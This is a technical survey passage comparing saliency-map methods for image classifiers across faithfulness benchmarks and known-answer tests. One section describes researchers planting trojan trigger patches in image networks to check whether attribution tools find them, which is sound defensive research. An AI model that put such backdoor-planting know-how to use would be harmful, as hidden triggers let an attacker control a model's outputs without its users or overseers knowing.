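If all these scores measured faithfulness, they would rank maps similarly. Tomsett and colleagues checked this with a network that classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the network, removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient times input came first if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and a version of SHAP came first if they used random colours.

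The ranking of methods reversed when Tomsett and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, a test in which a good map should leave the output almost unchanged. The edge detector was among the best and gradient times input was last. They suggest that edge detectors do well by giving low ranks to large areas of even colour, which the network can lose without much harm. Painting over the pixels along an edge with one colour also leaves the edge visible, but with a different contrast.

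They also tested whether a score ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next. Their measure, Krippendorff's α, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. Excluding the edge detector, whose rank varied less between images than the ranks of the real methods, lowered the highest value to 0.37. The average scores were very precise because there were 10,000 test images, but knowing which method is better on average is little help in predicting which will be better on a particular image.

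For each method, Tomsett and colleagues also compared the drop in output from removing the top pixels with the drop from removing the bottom ones. For SHAP, the two drops had a correlation of 0.77 across images. If the scores mainly reflected the quality of the maps, images with a larger drop from removing the top pixels should have a smaller drop from removing the bottom ones. The positive correlation suggests that the scores partly measure how easily the network's confidence falls on a given image, regardless of the map. These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as showing that scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

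Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to more scores and eight datasets. They too found that the scores seem to measure different things, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another. They recommend running a new benchmark for each application.

Stassin and colleagues ran a broader check with 14 scores, nine saliency methods and three dummy maps: random numbers, an edge detector, and a fixed blob in the middle of the image. They used 2,000 images from each of two datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two scores rank all the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. No pair of the six faithfulness scores agreed significantly on every network and dataset. On ImageNet, μFidelity and a similar correlation score agreed most closely, with a τ of 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG-16. By contrast, two scores for a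 map's simplicity had a τ of at least 0.94 in every case.

They also checked how well each faithfulness score agreed with itself across black, white and two kinds of random baseline. For pixel-by-pixel deletion, τ sometimes fell below 0.2, while for deletion in 14 × 14 pixel patches it stayed above 0.85. This favours patch deletion, which creates fewer scattered dots, but it still ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50. None of the six scores consistently ranked all three dummy maps poorly.

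Nieradzik and colleagues found similar instability when they compared rankings across their 15 combinations of network and dataset. The average τ was 0.24 for deletion, so two rankings put only about 62% of pairs of methods in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Insertion onto a blurred image reached 0.43, and their own test reached 0.47. Some of this variation may be real, since a method could suit one network better than another. Only a test with a known correct map could separate such differences from errors in the score. Tomsett and colleagues tried to build such a test, but it worked only with very simple models, whose results didn't match those for larger ones.

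## Head-to-head results on image classifiers

Five recent studies scored white-box and black-box methods on the same image classifiers. They disagree about which kind does better, largely because they tested different black-box methods.

In 2024, Muzellec and colleagues compared RISE, Sobol, HSIC and occlusion with nine methods that use gradients. A later study by Møller and colleagues compared nine methods, of which only RISE was black-box. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared ten gradient-based methods with one black-box method, occlusion. The LATEC benchmark, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), and the 2024 study by Gevaert and colleagues use more scores but leave out RISE and its successors.

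| Study | Networks | Images | Methods (black-box ones) | Main result reported | Leading method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzellec and colleagues | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, ViT | 1,280 from ImageNet | 13 (RISE, Sobol, HSIC, occlusion) | Insertion minus deletion | RISE on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, HSIC on ViT |
| Møller and colleagues | ResNet-50, VGG16, ConvNeXt, ViT | 1,000 from ImageNet | 9 (RISE) | Insertion minus deletion | Ra-NEM |
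| Kowsar and colleagues | ResNet-50, ViT, CLIP | 5,000 from ImageNet, plus ten medical datasets | 11 (occlusion) | Average rank on six measures | SmoothGrad on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT, occlusion on CLIP |
| Klein and colleagues | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0, DeiT | ImageNet, aerial photographs, retinal scans | 17 (occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP) | Average rank on 11 faithfulness scores | DeepLIFT SHAP |
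| Gevaert and colleagues | A small convolutional network, ResNet-20, ResNet-18 | 256 from each of eight datasets | 17 (LIME, KernelSHAP) | 14 separate scores | Varies with dataset and score |

ResNet, VGG16, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks. Vision transformers, such as ViT and DeiT, cut the image into patches and relate them to one another through a mechanism called attention. The version of CLIP in the table is also a transformer, but its developers trained it to match images with captions. None of the networks used on ImageNet is newer than 2022.

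### RISE and gradients on ResNet-50

Muzellec and colleagues designed their comparison to test a filter that removes noise from gradients. They first set the missing pixels to zero, then repeated the test with random noise in their place. The table below gives the results without the filter. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses only the positive gradients.

| Method | Access | Insertion minus deletion | The same with a noise baseline | μFidelity | Seconds per 100 images |
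|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Black-box | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 626 |
| Sobol | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 578 |
| HSIC | Black-box | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 456 |
| Occlusion | Black-box | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 368 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Grey-box | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM | Grey-box | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 5.2 |
| VarGrad | White-box | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 41.5 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | White-box | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 42.1 |
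| Guided backpropagation | White-box | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 8.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | White-box | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | White-box | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

With the zero baseline, the black-box method RISE scored 0.41, more than twice the plain gradient's 0.18. But the white-box methods VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, at 0.36, beat every black-box method except RISE, and occlusion scored 0.20. (Another table in the same paper gives occlusion 0.17, just below the plain gradient.) The four black-box methods average 0.32 and the seven white-box methods 0.27, while scores within each group span about 0.2, so the choice of method within a group matters more than the choice of group.

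The gap between black-box and white-box methods is clearer when noise replaces the removed pixels. HSIC, RISE and Sobol score between 0.33 and 0.36, while the best white-box method, guided backpropagation, scores 0.28. Integrated Gradients drops from 0.24 in the first test to 0.06. Its scores are relative to a baseline, usually zero, so they may not predict the effect of replacing pixels with noise. VarGrad's drop from 0.36 to 0.16 is harder to explain because it has no such baseline. Much of the white-box methods' success in the first test depended on how the researchers removed pixels.

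RISE came last on μFidelity. To test whether a map's texture affects the scores, Muzellec and colleagues also scored 1,000 random maps with a smooth blob in a random place and 1,000 with the blob's pixels scattered over the image. The blobs had a μFidelity of 0.14 and the scattered pixels 0.31, so RISE's smooth maps may have put it at a disadvantage. But smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because Sobol and HSIC also produce smooth maps and had the highest μFidelity. Sampling error in RISE's importance scores may also have contributed, since μFidelity depends on the size of those scores as well as their order.

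In this check, the plain gradient scored barely better than randomly scattered pixels on deletion (0.127 against 0.138), but clearly better on insertion (0.316 against 0.179).

### Convolutional networks and transformers

RISE's large lead over Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 does not extend to all networks. The next table shows the insertion-minus-deletion scores from the two studies that tested both methods.

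| Network | Study | RISE | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM++ | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Muzellec and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.33 | – |
| ResNet-50 | Møller and colleagues | 0.568 | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.484 | 0.607 |
| VGG16 | Møller and colleagues | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.502 | 0.395 |
| ConvNeXt | Muzellec and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.02 | – |
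| ConvNeXt | Møller and colleagues | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.158 | 0.321 | 0.468 |
| ViT | Muzellec and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.09 | – | – |
| ViT | Møller and colleagues | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.325 | 0.254 | 0.506 |
| Average of four | Møller and colleagues | 0.422 | 0.374 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.494 |

RISE is well ahead of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and VGG16. On ConvNeXt and ViT, the two nearly tie in one study, and Integrated Gradients leads in the other. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps suit the older convolutional networks but not networks that process an image in patches. VarGrad varies even more, sharing second place on ResNet-50 but coming last on ConvNeXt, where Muzellec and colleagues measured a score of −0.09. A negative score means average confidence was higher while the top-ranked pixels were being removed than while they were being restored.

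RISE's apparent weakness on ConvNeXt in Møller and colleagues' main comparison may result mainly from the combination of baselines, a blurred image for insertion and zeros for deletion. When they tested each baseline separately, RISE beat Integrated Gradients every time: by 0.266 to 0.138 with noise, 0.267 to 0.191 with zeros, and 0.198 to 0.160 with blur. RISE also did better when they removed parts of the image in order of importance until the network changed its answer. This took an average of 44% of the image with RISE and 53% with Integrated Gradients.

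Ra-NEM has the highest average, 0.494, but its developers trained it on almost exactly the quantity this test measures. Even so, they found no highly significant difference between Ra-NEM and RISE on ResNet-50, or between Ra-NEM and Integrated Gradients on ViT. Five further training runs for ResNet-50 gave scores from 0.581 to 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main results and not far above RISE's 0.568. Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16, but it leads clearly on ConvNeXt with every kind of replacement.

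Information bottleneck attribution averaged 0.455 on the three convolutional networks, and RISE averaged 0.451. A black-box method can thus match an elaborate white-box search on this score, although RISE took about 50 times as long.

### Occlusion on natural and medical images

Kowsar and colleagues ranked each method on six measures and averaged the ranks. Three were insertion, deletion and infidelity. Two others, PIC and AIC, restore the top-ranked regions to a blurred image. PIC records the network's confidence, and AIC records whether its answer is correct. The sixth, sensitivity, is how much slight noise in the image changes the map.

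On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165), as one might expect from its coarse maps. Insertion minus deletion was 0.481 for SmoothGrad, 0.465 for Grad-CAM, 0.265 for Integrated Gradients, 0.175 for occlusion and 0.101 for the plain gradient.

Across all the datasets, however, occlusion had the best average rank on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that gradients are less reliable for this model. They think CLIP's gradients reflect its training to match images with captions more than they reflect the boundaries between classes, and that occlusion avoids this problem because it doesn't use gradients.

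The data barely support this conclusion. On ImageNet with CLIP, occlusion had a worse insertion-minus-deletion score than Integrated Gradients (0.144 against 0.230). Occlusion's lead comes from the medical images, where some of the measures seem to have failed. On at least six of the ten medical datasets, its best or joint-best PIC was exactly 0.500, with no variation between images. On one set of retinal photographs, occlusion had the best insertion score, 0.929, and the worst deletion score, 0.905. CLIP was evidently confident about most of the altered images, whichever pixels they contained.

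The PIC and AIC results are identical for every method in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. This is almost certainly an error, since the two metrics measure different things, and it means the average rank counts the same result twice. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, counting it once would change Grad-CAM's average rank from 4.50 to 5.20 and occlusion's from 5.33 to 6.00.

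The ranks in the paper differ from those in its supplement. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the paper gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67, which puts it first. The supplement gives it 4.50, behind guided backpropagation at 3.83. For CLIP, the paper ranks SmoothGrad first, while the supplement ranks it fifth. The supplement's ResNet-50 ranks are probably more reliable, because they follow from the scores listed beside them.

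Occlusion's sensitivity on ResNet-50 is also suspicious, because it is exactly zero for all 5,000 images. Adding noise to an image should change the network's outputs at least slightly, which should change occlusion's map too. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the zero to the method having no random element, but the plain gradient has none either, and its sensitivity was 0.477.

The comparison between ViT and CLIP is also less controlled than Kowsar and colleagues suggest. They say the two networks share a design, so they attribute the different rankings to training. But the supplement lists a ViT with 16-pixel-wide patches and a CLIP model with 32-pixel-wide patches, so design could also explain the different rankings.

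Rankings on ImageNet can transfer poorly to medical images. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the worst average rank (7.78) of the 11 methods on CT scans. The plain gradient, which was second to last on ImageNet, tied for the best rank on CT scans and ranked first on ultrasound. Some of the same faulty measures contribute to these ranks, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### LIME and KernelSHAP in the broader benchmarks

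In LATEC, the black-box methods did badly. Klein and colleagues ranked 17 methods on each of 11 faithfulness scores, combining the results for three networks and three image datasets. LIME and KernelSHAP had the worst average ranks, at 14.7 and 14.3, and Occlusion was 11th at 9.3. DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients had the best, at 4.8 and 5.9. Both are white-box methods that average their explanations over many baselines.

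These results are stronger evidence against LIME and KernelSHAP than against black-box access. Both methods need someone to divide the image into parts, and Klein and colleagues report that the results depend strongly on this division and that finding a good one takes a long time. On point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in space and have fewer features than photographs, LIME had the best average rank of 14 methods. LIME had no access to the model's internals there either, so the difference probably comes from the number of features and how LIME groups them.

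Occlusion ranked second on one correlation-based faithfulness score but 16th on a test that removes pixels one by one. Klein and colleagues also checked whether the scores agreed with one another more than random rankings would. For Expected Gradients, they agreed more than random rankings in every combination of network and dataset, compared with 78% for KernelSHAP, 33% for Integrated Gradients and none for occlusion. Occlusion's average rank of 9.3 is therefore a poor guide to its performance on any particular score.

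Klein and colleagues chose the settings for each method by looking at the maps, to avoid tuning the methods to the scores. This may have favoured settings that produce plausible maps over faithful ones. They found the top methods kept their positions under other reasonable settings.

Gevaert and colleagues found that two black-box methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, performed much like the white-box Grad-CAM family on small colour photographs from two datasets. All of these methods produce coarse maps. They beat fine-grained white-box methods such as DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients on some scores and lost to them on others. The same pattern appeared on three datasets of larger photographs. The coarseness of a method's maps is thus a better guide to its scores than whether it uses gradients.

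For one of the 14 scores, Gevaert and colleagues pasted an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to change the network's answer, into the image and measured how well a map's top pixels covered it. Coarse maps usually did best on this score, while finer maps tended to do better when the researchers deleted the top-ranked pixels. They caution that a few pixels may cause most of a patch's effect, in which case a precise map would score poorly for leaving out the rest.

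The ranking of even two closely related white-box methods, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP applies DeepLIFT with many baselines, which takes much more computation. By most scores, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10 photographs, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT won on most images by almost every score.

### Running times

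White-box methods have a much clearer advantage in speed than in faithfulness. On the same graphics processor, Muzellec and colleagues needed 0.78 seconds to compute plain gradient maps for 100 images with ResNet-50 and 626 seconds to run RISE. At the speeds they measured, the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet would take six and a half minutes with the gradient, six hours with Integrated Gradients and 87 hours with RISE. RISE took about 800 times as long as the gradient on both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and about 1,100 times as long on ViT.

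Møller and colleagues found an even larger gap on a faster processor. RISE took about 1,600 times as long as the plain gradient, averaged over their four networks. Smooth Pixel Mask took nearly 600 times as long, and information bottleneck attribution about 30 times. Ra-NEM took half as long as the gradient, not counting 12 to 16 minutes of training for each network.

Some of these differences come from the software. Guided backpropagation needs the same number of passes as the plain gradient, yet it took ten times as long in Muzellec and colleagues' test. Grad-CAM should need slightly less computation than a full gradient, but it took nearly seven times as long. RISE took several hundred times as long as the gradient mostly because it runs the network thousands of times; the gap is too large for software to explain.

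RISE took about six seconds per image, which is acceptable for a doctor examining one scan but too slow for analysing live video. The published comparisons don't show which kind of method is better for a fixed computing budget. VarGrad scored 0.36 in 42 seconds and RISE scored 0.41 in 626 seconds, but Muzellec and colleagues did not limit the black-box methods to the time the gradient methods took.

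### Agreements and reversals between studies

Some results recur on almost every network. The studies by Muzellec, Møller, Kowsar and their colleagues provide ten pairings of a study with a network. Integrated Gradients scored higher than the plain gradient on insertion minus deletion in all ten, though by only 0.001 in one. RISE beat the plain gradient in all seven pairings that include it. Occlusion scored below Integrated Gradients in all six pairings with both methods, and usually somewhat above the plain gradient. LATEC's average ranks also put Integrated Gradients highest among these three, followed by Occlusion and then the plain gradient.

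RISE uses only the network's outputs and Integrated Gradients uses its gradients, but both evaluate the network on many altered versions of the image. The plain gradient is computed only at the original image, and occlusion hides only one region at a time. The recurring ranking suggests that a wider range of altered inputs helps a method on these tests, with or without gradients. The exception is the noise baseline on ResNet-50, where Integrated Gradients scored well below both the plain gradient and occlusion.

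Expected Gradients has one of the most contradictory records. Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice, and it came first of 17 methods on their insertion score. But it came eighth of nine when Møller and colleagues tested it under its other name, Grad-SHAP, averaging 0.343 compared with 0.374 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad also has conflicting results on ResNet-50, scoring slightly below Integrated Gradients in Muzellec and colleagues' test and far above it in Kowsar and colleagues' test.

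The studies' results also differ on stability, meaning how little a map changes when the image changes slightly. Møller and colleagues found that the plain gradient was the second least stable of their nine methods and that RISE was among the more stable. In LATEC, the plain gradient was the second most stable of 17 methods, while LIME and KernelSHAP were the least stable.

Units may explain part of this disagreement. Muzellec and colleagues measured an average change of 0.003 for VarGrad on ResNet-50 and 0.55 for RISE. On ConvNeXt, VarGrad's change was one ten-billionth. VarGrad's scores are variances of gradients, which can be so small that a map changes completely while the measured distance stays tiny. When Muzellec and colleagues combined faithfulness, μFidelity and stability into one total, VarGrad came first on ResNet-50 with 0.82. By the same formula, RISE gets 0.20, which would place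 it ninth of 13. This ranking probably reflects the units more than the quality of the maps.

Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings usually carry over from one dataset or network to another, except for methods like Grad-CAM and LRP. Gevaert and colleagues and Kowsar and colleagues conclude the opposite and advise users to test methods on their own model and data. LATEC's rankings are probably steadier because they average over 11 scores and include two methods that do badly on almost all the images. Users choosing among the better methods therefore have less reason to expect the order to carry over.

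Absolute scores are the least comparable results across studies. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the plain gradient's insertion-minus-deletion score was 0.10, 0.18 or 0.40, depending on the study. This range is wider than the gap between RISE and the plain gradient in either study that tested both. The studies used different versions of the network and different replacements for missing pixels, and Kowsar and colleagues kept only images that the network had classified correctly. Comparing a new method's score with one from an older paper can therefore make either white-box or black-box methods look better.

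## Tests on models whose decisive features are known

In a known-answer test, researchers build the model or the data so that they know at least some of the features that decide the output, then check the saliency map against those features. Comparisons on ordinary photographs can't show which map is right, because nobody knows which features the network used. Most known-answer tests delete no pixels and use no baseline, so they avoid much of the dispute over removal scores.

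These tests sacrifice realism so that the decisive features can be known. *AttributionLab* (2023), a fully synthetic test, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive beside real data and networks, and proposes using them to check methods before deployment. A method that fails such a test has a definite fault, but one that passes may still fail on natural features.

### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

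Adding a feature to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) give the example of X-rays from a cancer centre that stamps the time in one corner. A network might learn to diagnose cancer from the timestamp, or it might ignore the timestamp and use the medical signs, as a doctor would. A saliency map that marks the timestamp as irrelevant would be wrong in the first case and right in the second.

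*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares saliency maps between pairs of models and pairs of inputs where a feature should matter more in one member of the pair than in the other. Some methods were more likely than others to credit features wrongly. Zhou and colleagues object to some earlier tests, including this one, because a network trained to classify backgrounds could rely on the background alone, even if the object in front also correlates with the label.

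Their own solution is to spoil the other evidence. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r),

which is 50% for r = 0.5. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A network that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. It may also be using the watermark's absence, so a correct map of a negative image can highlight the empty spot where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count all the pixels that the artefact could alter, in both classes.

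In one study, researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to distinguish similar species of bird in images with artefacts such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, almost all of a saliency map's total score should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, it received 69% of SHAP's total score on average, whereas a map of random numbers would give it about 40%.

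### Planted trigger patches

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted bugs called trojans in an image-classifying network. They pasted a small patch into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. After training, a smiley-face patch anywhere in a photograph made the network label it "bullfrog" 96% of the time. The patches were 64 pixels wide in 224 × 224 images, covering about 8% of each image.

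The researchers planted the same patches in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 and ran 16 saliency methods on 100 images containing a patch. Six methods perturb the input, and ten use gradients or related backward passes. The researchers scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They used an edge detector as the baseline.

Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling did modestly better than it on average. So five of the six perturbation methods did better on average, compared with one of the ten gradient-based methods. This is some of the best evidence for black-box methods, because the network's answer did depend on the patch and the test removed nothing from the image.

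The scoring probably helped occlusion, however. As with Gevaert and colleagues' adversarial patches, a precise map scores lower if only part of the patch matters. A map that scored a quarter of the patch equally and everything else zero would have a correlation of only about 0.48. Occlusion hides square blocks, so its maps suit a square target. Two of the four patches also worked only on one kind of object, such as a green star on a wallet. A faithful map of that image should also assign some importance to the wallet, which would lower the map's score.

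Casper and colleagues add that occlusion is known to work poorly on small features, large features and sets of features, so it may miss other kinds of bug. They also warn that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make triggers much easier to find than real faults. That makes the failure of so many methods more worrying, though the researchers are unsure how much failing should count against a tool. The test also assumes that the user already has images containing the trigger, but someone looking for an unknown fault may have none.

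### Regions that cannot affect the output

Guaranteeing that a feature has no effect is easier than measuring how much effect it has. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, put four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the network's convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end. The output for the top left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three, so a saliency method that gives them any credit for that output is wrong under any definition of importance.

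The score is the share of positive credit that lands in the correct cell:

L = positive scores in the correct cell / positive scores in the whole grid.

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores ¼. The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left one, to detect methods that highlight every dog, including the one that isn't part of the classifier's input.

Gradient methods were nearly perfect on VGG11 and ResNet-18. This was almost guaranteed, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since hiding a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. Grad-CAM highlighted both dogs. It gives each activation map a single weight for the whole grid, so it can't distinguish the dog that the output came from.

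RISE did poorly, with maps that pointed to the right cell for about half of the images and were noisy for the rest. Rao and colleagues blame the random masks, which give equal credit to all pixels that are visible together. They also used only 1,000 masks, far fewer than Petsiuk and colleagues did. More masks might not be enough, because RISE gives even irrelevant pixels the model's average output, which counts as credit in the wrong cells unless it is subtracted.

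DiFull can't test whether the scores within the correct cell are accurate, as Rao and colleagues point out. A map of random noise confined to that cell would get a perfect result. Guided backpropagation also passed, although it barely responds to the choice of class. The test does detect scores outside the correct cell, which are definitely errors, and both gradients and occlusion avoid them.

### Applying every method at the same layer

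Rao and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual comparisons between white-box methods. Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short part of the network after that layer. An input gradient has the much harder task of explaining the whole network. They therefore applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

The most relevant results for this comparison come from an older version of the grid test, in which the whole grid passes through one ordinary network. At the input, gradient methods put positive scores outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did badly at early layers. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over other gradient methods therefore comes from the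 layer at which it is applied, not from its formula.

Occlusion also improved at later layers, but there it hides activations instead of pixels, so it is no longer a black-box method. RISE did poorly at every layer. A user with internal access can explain only the last part of a network, where the features are less noisy and easier to locate, but the resulting map doesn't show how the earlier layers produced those features.

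In the older test, the correct answer is not fully known. If two photographs show different breeds of dog, the network may use one as evidence for the other, so a map that highlights both could be right. DiFull removes this doubt by cutting the connections that would allow this, but it therefore tests a network that nobody would use in practice.

### Questions about a single object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) reports the test most favourable to methods that propagate scores backwards. It uses computer-drawn scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" It answers 98% of these simple questions correctly, so its answers must usually depend on the object asked about. The test does not alter the images or the network.

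Two measures compare the map with the object's outline. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls on the object. If the object contains K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that lie on it. The table's last column covers only objects of more than 1,000 pixels, in images of 128 × 128 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects |
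|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Arras and colleagues tested no black-box methods, because they wanted methods that use only the input and the trained network and, with few exceptions, return the same map each time they are run on the same input. Their results show how far white-box methods can differ on one network, but not whether RISE or occlusion would have done better.

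They also chose the best settings for each method on the benchmark itself, which a user who doesn't know the decisive features can't do. Integrated Gradients did best with the average colour of the images as its baseline, and both of its scores fell to 0.27 with a black baseline. The average colour probably did better because it is close to the grey of the background, so the background almost disappears from the map whatever the network does. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Samek helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, and the team tried many combinations of its rules.

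The winning version of that method applied essentially the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer, and Sixt and colleagues had proved that this rule makes maps insensitive to the later layers. Arras and colleagues suggest that the problem may become serious only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer network. The design of the test could also explain the apparent conflict. Each map explained the network's answer, and nobody compared the maps for "metal" and "rubber" on the same sphere. The question changes the activations inside the network, so a rule that traces strong activations can find the sphere without showing why the network chose "metal". The same probably applies to guided backpropagation, which did well here after failing the test with random weights.

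Grad-CAM's very low scores are partly due to object size. On the large objects, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. On those objects, the plain gradient also caught up with Integrated Gradients in mass accuracy, but not in rank accuracy.

An object's outline is a fair standard here because the plain background gives the network almost nothing else to use. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that shadows are an exception, but the results were much the same for questions about colour, where the answer can be found only in the object itself. With medical images, a network may rely on something other than the signs of disease, such as a hospital's timestamp. Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps of chest X-rays with outlines that radiologists had drawn around those signs, so agreement with the outlines measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

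### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, compared white-box and black-box methods on drawings of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program can redraw a bird without its beak, so removing the part doesn't leave a hole in the picture. The researchers removed random parts from half of the training images so that the networks learned to handle incomplete birds.

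For each part, they measured how much the logit fell when the program removed it, and compared this with the map's total score inside the part. Their measure of correctness is

½ + ½ × (average rank correlation over the images),

so 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. This is still a removal test, but the pictures are no longer off-distribution. The overall score in the table also includes completeness and contrastivity. A complete map marks enough parts to identify the species without marking irrelevant ones. For contrastivity, the researchers pick two other species that share different parts with the bird, and the map for each should favour the parts of that species.

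| Method | Access | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT | Average correctness | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Black-box | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM | Grey-box | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | White-box | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

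RISE has the highest average correctness, and Integrated Gradients has the highest overall score. On ResNet-50, the differences in correctness are small, and the figure for Integrated Gradients could differ by about 0.02 or 0.03 between two training runs of the same network. On ViT, RISE's lead of 0.14 is too large to be explained by such variation, and its correctness of 0.79 was the highest of all 24 combinations of method and network in the study.

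Integrated Gradients leads overall because of its scores on the other measures, above all contrastivity. On ResNet-50, it favoured the right species' parts in 98% of comparisons, compared with 61% for RISE and 50% for guessing. RISE would be the better choice on ViT for finding which parts the answer depended on, but Integrated Gradients would be better on all three networks for finding why the network preferred one species to another.

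LIME gave each pixel only a binary score, so Hesse and colleagues could not calculate its correctness or contrastivity. It scored about the same as Integrated Gradients on completeness, a much better result than its last place in the LATEC benchmark. This may be because birds with five clearly separated parts suit a method that works with patches.

Hesse and colleagues concede that removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent, so their test, like occlusion, can miss the importance of parts that can substitute for each other. They also note that correctness was low for every method. The methods usually found the relevant parts but often ranked them wrongly.

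### Features that help without carrying information

Even when a model's decisive features are known, researchers disagree about what a saliency map should show. One disagreement concerns suppressor variables, which carry no information about the correct answer but help a model remove noise from features that do. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) give the example of the lighting in a photograph's background, which doesn't reveal what the object is but which a model can use to correct the object's brightness.

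They analyse a case with two features:

x₁ = z + n₁,  x₂ = n₂,

where z is the class, +1 or −1, and n₁ and n₂ are random noise. If n₁ and n₂ each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier uses the sign of x₁ − 0.8x₂. Subtracting 0.8x₂ reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6, which raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. Yet x₂ alone can't predict the class better than chance.

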